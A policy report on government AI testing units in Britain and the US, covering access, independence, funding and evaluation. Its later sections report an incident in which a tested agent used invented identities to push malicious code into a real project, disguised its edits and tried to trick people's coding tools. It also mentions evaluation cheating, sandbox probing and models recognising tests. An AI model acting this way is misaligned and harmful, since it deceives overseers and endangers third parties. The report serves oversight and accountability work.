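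Access to models, documents and staff does little to help officials decide whether to act unless ministers have set a limit on acceptable risk, and it is dangerous to let officials stop a release if they cannot see the evidence. A government with time for only one short bill should probably start with rules on access, incident reporting and whistleblowers, because what it learns from them would help it write the rest of the legislation.

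A new law would also have to define what officials are entitled to test. As eWeek notes, a legal duty could cover only the underlying model, or it could cover an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's July tests suggest it should cover the agent, because a model that can only answer questions could not have tried to plant the code.

#### Keeping the regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes a similar view, arguing that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. An engineer at a developer may tell a fellow researcher about a fault they don't fully understand, but would call a lawyer before telling someone who can fine the company.

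In British aviation, for example, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, while a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the rules for airlines and manufacturers.

Separation requires more staff. The enforcement work in the earlier example needs about 22 people, many of whom must be able to follow a technical argument. A regulator staffed mainly by lawyers would soon have the same difficulty the SEC had with Madoff. If the regulator hired its own testers, it would compete with AISI for the same few people, so it would probably do better to borrow some of AISI's testers for each case.

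The two bodies would then need a rule about which findings AISI passes to the regulator. AISI would have to share some findings to reduce the disconnection that worries the Ada Lovelace Institute, but companies would treat it as part of the regulator if it shared them all. A workable rule might require AISI to report any finding above a published severity level, and leave the regulator to use its own powers to demand the evidence from the company.

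### The government's case for voluntary cooperation

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, refused to make such testing a legal requirement.

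Reynolds told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. That would deprive British organisations of tools they need to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear AISI could also lose its early access if a new regulator is created. The government would prefer an international agreement, which it hopes to advance when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

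Voluntary cooperation has produced results. By April 2026, AISI's findings had led developers to change models before release, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. AISI was also able to test Mythos Preview. No legal power would have guaranteed that access, because Anthropic wasn't selling the model to the British public.

The government is also right that Britain has limited leverage. Ritchie and colleagues observe that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million. A developer that disliked a British rule would lose fairly little by launching there a few months late, and the complaints would come from British customers.

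However, Britain had no such law in September, and AISI still lost access because of a decision in Washington. A British law might not have helped, since a company facing an American order to withhold a model and a British order to provide it would very likely obey the American one. The episode is strong evidence that goodwill from the companies is not enough, but it does not strongly support either side of the debate.

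Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so Reynolds' warning that rules are useless with "no one to regulate" is too strong. Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Following Byrne's approach, Britain could pass a modest law that companies would find hard to resist. Developers would have to give AISI a model before selling it in Britain, but could launch elsewhere whenever they liked. A company that stayed out of a market this size to avoid a three-week test would face awkward questions. AISI would sometimes see a model later than it does now, so the voluntary agreements would need to continue alongside the law, but the law would guarantee a minimum level of access.

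The government seems undecided. In July Narayan did not rule out legislation, and in October he told MPs that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That month the government also proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, a cyber security law could give Britain some of the powers that Reynolds argued against in December.

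### Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The Prime Minister has suggested going beyond early access and placing experts inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant.

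Resident inspectors live near the plant and work there full time. They walk round the site, watch tests and sit in on the operator's meetings. They also read the plant's list where workers record anything broken or doubtful. For subjects that need deeper knowledge, such as radiation protection, the NRC sends specialists from a regional office.

Federal rules require the operator to admit inspectors immediately and let them go wherever regular employees can, subject to the same security checks. The operator must also give them a free private office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can speak to workers in private, and the law forbids employers from punishing anyone for raising a safety concern.

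An AI inspector would need somewhat different rights. They would learn little by walking round a developer's office, because most of the work happens on computers and the models may be training in data centres elsewhere. The closest equivalent is an account on the company's internal systems, with permission to read test results, incident reports and technical discussions without requesting each one. Companies could reasonably keep legal advice and medical records private. The law should define those exceptions, since a company that defined them itself could label anything embarrassing as legal advice.

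#### Staffing and rotation

The earlier example put two inspectors at each of five developers. If new inspectors again need six months to become useful and spend their last two months preparing to leave, the unit needs more than ten people to have ten fully effective at any time.

| Length of posting | Share of time fully effective | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% | 15 |
| 3 years | 78% | 13 |
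| 5 years | 87% | 12 |
| 7 years | 90% | 11 |

Even the lowest figure is more than half the example unit's 20 testers, and it excludes the head office specialists who would answer the inspectors' questions.

The NRC limits residents to seven years at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect, and restricts the shares they can own. Seven years would be too long at a frontier developer, because the company could later hire an inspector at several times a government salary, which a power plant can rarely do. Three-year postings seem a fair compromise, with start dates staggered so that each company always has one inspector who knows it well. The waiting period proposed earlier for testers would matter even more for residents.

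#### What residents can miss

Resident inspectors do not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In places only an inner lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressurised water. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout. Congress's audit office found in 2004 that NRC staff had known of several warning signs, including filters that kept clogging, but had not recognised what they meant.

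The inspectors had nearly all the access they could want but lacked a particular piece of knowledge. New kinds of AI failure appear every few months, so residents would need to return to the unit regularly to work on current tests. Someone who only observed for three years would be out of date well before the posting ended.

NRC inspectors also have authority because a plant cannot run without a licence from the agency. A British inspector at a company in San Francisco would need the consent of the company and, in practice, of the US government. Britain could begin with Google DeepMind in London, where its law applies directly. Placing two inspectors there for a year would cost about £300,000 at the example unit's rates. The trial would show whether they learn enough from the company's internal systems to justify taking two people away from testing.

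## Keeping the unit's findings and funding independent

Skilled testers with good access to a model may still have no say over what happens to their results. CAISI, the American testing body, kept testing throughout 2026, but between April and November it lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its findings and began answering informally to the White House. Officials did this without changing any law, because no law sets out the centre's duties.

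### CAISSI from 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave the US AI Safety Institute a new purpose before anyone interfered with its findings. He turned it into what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The centre kept its job of testing models for security risks.

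In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and dropped him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says the White House intervened, four days after he started, and attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon.

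The department's explanation gives no actual reason, so it doesn't contradict the press reports. The Anthropic explanation relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the timing and is probably at least part of the truth. If the worry had been a conflict of interest, the department could have asked Burns to sell any shares and stay out of tests of Anthropic's models.

Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took the post instead. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website that month without explanation.

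#### The halt to publication

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the government implemented the President's new executive order on AI. It followed growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people attack networks or make biological weapons.

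Secrecy can be justified, because an attacker could use a detailed report to choose a model. But the order also required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results. Some officials thought this gave a new group work the centre was already doing. So the halt may have had as much to do with who controls testing as with the danger of publishing.

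The centre did publish two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges the model's hacking skills to be similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average of the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

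In late 2024, by contrast, the centre and its British counterpart published joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. As of early December 2026, NIST's news list showed no model assessment after Kimi K3's, although the centre was again issuing draft guidance, including a document on measuring how much a model helps its user. Americans can therefore read the centre's advice on testing methods and its assessments of two Chinese models, but very little about what it has found in the models they are most likely to use.

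#### Fall's resignation and Congress's questions

Fall resigned in July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. An official later indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In April, though, the department's spokesman had simply called Fall "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks but had not done so by early November.

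Members of both parties objected to the administration's treatment of the centre. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August five Democratic senators wrote about federal oversight of frontier models more generally (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have real security concerns, but warned of harm if its decisions were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", as quoted by CyberScoop.

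Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the most specific questions. He asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from the website and the halt to reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the centre to study this and publish where appropriate. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both directors, for which the evidence is fairly good in Burns's case but weak in Fall's.

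#### The move towards the White House

The centre got its present name from President Trump's September order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that he issued the order as technology executives signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The new name does not change the centre's tests, but NIST's scientists now write "SI systems" in technical guidance because the President prefers the term. Cabinet members have adopted it too. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Homeland Security Secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

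In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

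### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The hope of more influence has some basis, because the centre had little influence while it was independent. Transformer reports that in June the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market, and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. But senior figures, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, fought over the decision, and the tests seem to have had little effect on it. Officials who work in the same building as those people might at least be heard.

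Britain offers some support for this view, because AISI has continued to publish while working close to the head of government. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister, and its researchers' letter reached him within a day. In July it also released its results on two open-weight models and announced that it would test a third.

In the American case, though, one of the two people due to supervise the officials had helped order the halt to publication. His office also asked developers in September to hold back models from AISI. The centre's funding has not grown much either. In November its yearly allocation was still $10 million, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On present evidence, the centre has certainly lost independence, while a gain in influence is only possible. A published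 account of how its tests affected a decision on an American model would be good evidence of that gain.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts, whom no president could silence. They worked at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created and which opened in 1974 to serve only Congress. Before that, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, members had to vote on supersonic airliners and missile defences while relying heavily on experts from the agencies that wanted to build them.

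A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office and appointed its director for six years. The board also decided whether to approve studies that committees requested. For each approved study, staff recruited an advisory panel from companies, universities and interest groups, hired contractors for specialised parts, and sent the draft to outside reviewers. The finished report set out options for Congress but did not recommend one, which made it easier for both parties to use. The office produced about 750 reports. Near the end it had roughly 140 permanent staff, plus temporary ones, and a budget of about $22 million a year, which is well over $40 million in today's money and more than four times CAISSI's yearly allocation.

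Some of the reports mattered. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect missile shield was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office asked outside experts to review it and, with their backing, stood by it.

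The office closed in September 1995. Republicans had won control of Congress after promising to cut the legislature's spending, and the office was an easy target because few voters had heard of it, although it cost only about 1 per cent of Congress's budget. Critics also complained that its studies often took more than a year, too long for many bills, and that universities and other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives still resented its reports on missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an attempt to save it. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff.

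Other bodies have since taken over part of its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, began assessing technologies on a trial basis in 2002 and formed a dedicated team in 2019, which has grown to more than 100 people. Its reports often include policy options, as the old office's did. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions more quickly but usually does less original work. In 2019 the House tried to revive the old office with $6 million, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

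Congress has therefore regained much of the technical staff but not the board, which gave members of both parties a reason to defend the studies they had commissioned. None of these bodies tests frontier models either. But the GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records and could read CAISI's unpublished assessments and tell Congress whether they match what officials say in public. This would require only a few people who understand model testing, and the White House could not easily stop them from reporting.

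### Resources from the companies

An overseer can also come to depend on the companies it tests. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab and allocated it £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits and technical help, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Both companies will also give the lab access to relevant models.

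Neither company is offering a cash grant. If they provide everything they have offered, their contribution will be worth twice the government's money on paper, but it will probably cost them much less, because serving one more customer costs a developer less than the price it charges. The credits also influence which models the lab uses. A scientist with £100 million of free OpenAI credits will use OpenAI's models wherever they are good enough, and will learn more about their strengths and faults than about those of models from a company that gave nothing. That may do no harm when the lab is designing a vaccine, but it would do harm when the lab compares models to see which one helps a terrorist most.

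AISI's own ties to developers are mainly research agreements. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs for outside research. Such cooperation can produce work that neither side would easily do alone. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in both small and fairly large models.

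That result did not embarrass any particular company. Reporting a problem with one developer's newest model is a harder test of independence, and AISI has done this at least once. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in its July tests, although it relied on Anthropic for access. Britain could replace the credits with public money if it had to, but it could not buy early access to an unreleased model anywhere else. A threat to withdraw access would therefore probably put more pressure on AISI than a threat to withdraw funding.

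#### Scale's benchmark for CAISSI

CAISSI has also asked a company to help design its tests. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI models, signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025. The agreement's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67 per cent. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway.

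The division of work was sensible. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and a Scale executive said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. But this stops outsiders from checking them, and Scale has its own interests. It hopes to build more tests for the government, and Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025, four months after the agreement.

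CAISSI should therefore keep its own copy of the questions, write some replacements, and repeat the test on a few models, including one of Meta's. If its scores match Scale's, it can rely on Scale's other results with more confidence.

#### Detecting a changed finding

Company support has changed a finding if the unit would have reported something different without it. The clearest evidence would be a fault rated serious in a draft and minor in the final report, with a comment from the company but no new test in between. A unit should therefore keep every draft it shows a company, the company's comments, and the reason for each change. These records would also show when a company had a good reason to ask for a correction, as companies often do.

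Comparing donors with other companies is less reliable, because there are so few models. Suppose a unit tests 12 models from donors and 8 from other companies in a year, and finds serious faults in 3 of the donors' models and 4 of the others. The donors' fault rate is half that of the other companies, but a gap at least this large in their favour would appear by chance about one time in four, even if the unit treated everyone alike. The donors' rate could also be lower because they make safer models.

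A better check is to remove the developers' names from a sample of test records and ask outside experts to rate the faults again. Some records would still reveal their source, since models have recognisable styles. If the experts rated donors' faults as more serious than the unit had, but agreed with the unit about other developers' faults, the donors' support would be a likely explanation for the unit's leniency.

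None of this would catch a test that the unit never ran or a report that it never published. In medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues looked for missing reports in 2008 by comparing 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what had appeared in journals. The regulator had judged 36 trials negative or doubtful. Of those, 22 were never published in a journal, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. An AI unit could allow the same comparison by giving an outside auditor its list of planned tests each year, and the results as they come in, before any company or minister sees a draft.

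### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Protects against | Doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | A minister closing the unit or rewriting its job | Legislators withholding the money | Speed, if a new risk needs a new law |
| Fixed term for the head | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Pressure on the staff below | Democratic control, as a new government inherits the head |
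| Duty to publish | Quiet suppression of a report | Overuse of exceptions for secrets | Access, as companies may share less |
| Multi-year funding | A budget cut as punishment | A budget that was always too small | Democratic control over spending |
| Home outside a ministry | Direct orders from a minister | Ministers ignoring the unit | Access to secrets, and speed in a crisis |

A law would have helped CAISSI in 2026. Transformer argues that writing the centre's duties into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle and easier for it to recruit. The House bill on the centre would do this, but only for five years. A detailed law can also slow a unit down. AISI could add a team on criminal misuse in 2025 because a minister could change its priorities without new legislation, though it lost its work on bias the same way. A good compromise would put the unit's existence,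 its independence in reporting and its right to choose test methods into law, and leave the list of risks to ministers. Even a permanent law offers little protection if Congress can remove the whole budget in one year, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

Multi-year funding would have made that harder, though a determined legislature can usually change the budget early. Such funding also limits voters' control, since a newly elected government may have good reasons to spend less on AI testing. Three years of guaranteed money for the core staff seems reasonable, because it is long enough for anger over one report to pass but gives each government at least one chance to change the budget.

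A fixed term might have protected Burns, but only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. American courts have also been narrowing Congress's power to protect executive branch officials from dismissal by the president. The head of the GAO, who serves for 15 years, is safer because only Congress can remove him. But a director who was an expert in AI when appointed may be out of date well before a long term ends, so five years is probably long enough.

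#### What a duty to publish would require

A duty to publish deals most directly with what happened in June 2026. The law could require the unit to release a summary of each completed test within, say, 90 days. In the example unit's case, a developer would have more than two months after a three-week test to fix what the testers found. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but they would have to record the reason and give the full version to a committee of legislators with security clearance. The unit would also publish the number of reports it held back.

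Under such a rule Cairncross could still have kept a dangerous detail secret, but he could not have stopped every report on American models without telling Congress why. The main drawback is that where testing is voluntary, a developer that expects bad publicity may hand over its model later or not at all. Companies could reasonably be allowed to correct errors and protect trade secrets before publication, but not to approve the conclusions. A legal right of access would make the duty safer, because a company could no longer avoid an unwelcome report by refusing the test.

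#### Choosing a home

American legislators disagree about where to put the centre. The House bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to its own agency within the department. Some members have considered the Departments of Energy, War or State instead. They worry that the Commerce Department's role of promoting business can conflict with finding fault in American products. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists several tasks for the centre, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The same staff must therefore look for dangers in American models and argue against strict foreign rules for them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over nuclear power.

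Moving the centre to another department would replace that conflict with others. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and secure laboratories, but it also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The Department of War wants to use the most capable models itself, and has already fought with one developer over the terms. Full independence would avoid these conflicts but leave the centre outside the daily meetings where officials share intelligence and make decisions. The centre would probably do better to stay in the Commerce Department and give up the task of opposing foreign regulation, which any trade official could do.

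Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the official economic forecasts since 2010, is close to ministers but has a good deal of independence. An Act of 2011 gives it a right to the government information it needs and requires it to publish its forecasts. The Chancellor appoints its chair for five years, but a committee of MPs must agree to the appointment and to any dismissal. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office, and investors took the omission as a bad sign and sold government bonds. Investors would not react this way if a minister ignored a report on an AI model, so an AI unit would depend more on MPs and journalists to notice when its reports were ignored.

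AISI could have similar protection without leaving the Cabinet Office, where it needs to be for classified work and quick access to the Prime Minister. Its director would decide what to publish, subject to a narrow security exception, and a committee of MPs would have to approve the director's appointment or dismissal. Before Parliament passes a law, the Prime Minister could publish a letter committing ministers to these rules. A successor could cancel the letter, but would have to do so in public.

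## Judging whether government expertise is working

A unit with money, access and independence may still find nothing that matters. Its annual reports won't reveal this if they mostly count activity. CAISSI's total of more than 40 evaluations, for example, doesn't show whether any of them changed a model or a decision. An MP or auditor could use the tests below to judge whether a unit is working.

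| Test | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the unit check a developer's safety claim before release? | The claims it checked, with results and dates | Results arrive after launch, or always agree with the company | The unit may pick easy claims or share the company's blind spots |
| Do findings change products? | The finding, the company's reply and a retest | Companies thank the unit and release the model unchanged | The company may already have planned the change |
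| Do findings change ministers' decisions? | Advice dated before the decision, and the options ministers rejected | Ministers hear of risks first from companies or newspapers | Ministers may quote advice that suits them |
| Do experienced staff stay? | The share of technical staff from two years ago who still work there | Nobody can repeat last year's tests | People may stay because nobody else wants them |

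### Repeating a developer's tests

When AISI launched in 2023, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety. The government can keep that promise only if AISI can show when a developer is wrong.

In the earlier example, a company claims that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The unit sends 300 and the model answers nine. If the claim were true, the model would answer nine or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so the unit has good grounds to dispute it. Two answers out of 50 is a higher rate but weaker evidence, because two or more would occur in about one test in eleven even if the claim were true. An assessor should therefore ask how many requests each result is based on.

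Confirming that a model can't do something is harder than confirming that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful attempt shows a model can do at least that much, but a failed attempt sets no upper limit on its abilities. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a unit that reproduces a company's reassuring result may have stopped testing as early as the company did. If a unit always agrees with developers, the assessor should ask what it did differently from them.

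An auditor could randomly select some of the claims the unit checks from the developer's published safety reports, so that the unit can't check only those it expects to confirm. A result that arrives after launch still helps customers, but it is of little use for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

### Tracing a finding to a decision

Ministers say that AISI's findings have led developers to change models before release. To check this, MPs could ask, in private if necessary, for one example with four dates: when the company first knew of the fault, when AISI reported it, when the company changed the model, and when AISI confirmed that the change worked. If the company had scheduled the fix before AISI reported the fault, AISI's report probably made little difference.

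A simple count of the changes companies make would rate a unit higher for twenty trivial repairs than for one serious one, and a unit overseeing a careful developer might have nothing to report. The count should separate faults by severity and include those that companies declined to fix, which show how much voluntary cooperation can achieve.

A unit's influence on ministers is harder to trace because companies, other departments and foreign governments also advise them, and if everyone gave the same advice, nobody can tell whose mattered. The best evidence would be a decision in which a minister followed the unit's advice against the companies' wishes. Good advice can also leave no visible result, for instance when officials show that a frightening claim about a model is false and the minister rightly takes no action.

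### Measuring who stays

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30, according to UK AISI, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. There appears to be no published figure for how many of the early group remain.

Growth can hide heavy turnover. If 24 of AISI's first 30 technical staff had left and 94 people had joined, it would still have 100, but only six would have been there for more than two years. An assessor should ask how many of each year's recruits have stayed, and compare when people left with when their fixed terms were due to end.

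Public evidence on whether the UK AI Security Institute retains its leaders is mixed. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in 2024, was still advising it in 2026, but Geoffrey Irving is no longer its chief scientist. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and two other people held that title by November 2026.

Low staff turnover doesn't show that a unit has kept its knowledge. One check is to ask a recent recruit to repeat a year-old test using the unit's records. If the recruit can't, the method probably exists only in the memory of whoever designed it, and the unit will lose it when that person resigns.

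### The 122 test runs of July 2026

AISI published a lot about its own mistakes in the July 2026 cyber tests, so outsiders can judge the institute as well as the models. It wanted to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, using agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers switched off the developers' filters and gave the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would.

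| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers before using its invented identities. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

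The 21 per cent is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The runs influenced one another. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But other agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to succeed.

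#### How safe the testing was

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July. General security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour while a test was running.

The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI says in its defence that such settings were common practice among evaluators and had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

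Willison has the stronger argument. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it had seen warning signs in its own research. In April, an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Its researchers knew that agents look for routes their operators didn't intend, but the institute hadn't applied that knowledge to this test's settings.

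Private testing had similar failures that summer. A misconfiguration during tests by the security company Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about AISI's November letter. AISI at least detected its own incident and published an account within a week. It also planned an outside review by METR, which was sensible because AISI was founded to stop others from being the judges of their own work.

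AISI also lost testing time because of the incident. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and these changes. An assessor could check the new monitoring by having staff plant a harmless but forbidden action in a run, then timing how long it takes someone to stop it.

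#### What AISI learned about the model

In the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less often or less clearly.

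Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. The company and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The answer matters to customers because a model that behaves well only in tests is no safer in use.

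AISI does well here on checking a developer's claims, because without its own researchers the government would have had only Anthropic's explanation. It does less well on timing, because Anthropic had already launched the model in June. The clearest change so far is to AISI's own procedures, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the finding also changed an Anthropic product.

### The letter of 29 November and the four principles

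Besides the warning that Burnham read to MPs, AISI's directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

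Some of the letter's evidence came from the companies. According to ai-monitor's summary, Anthropic reported that AI models now lead 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. METR used internal company data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. AISI added its own results, including that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

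Burnham could have phoned the companies for their figures. The result on test recognition was more valuable coming from AISI, because a company has little reason to publicise evidence that its safety tests may be unreliable.

When he published the letter on 30 November, Burnham also set out four principles for an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office summarised as follows:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
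- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
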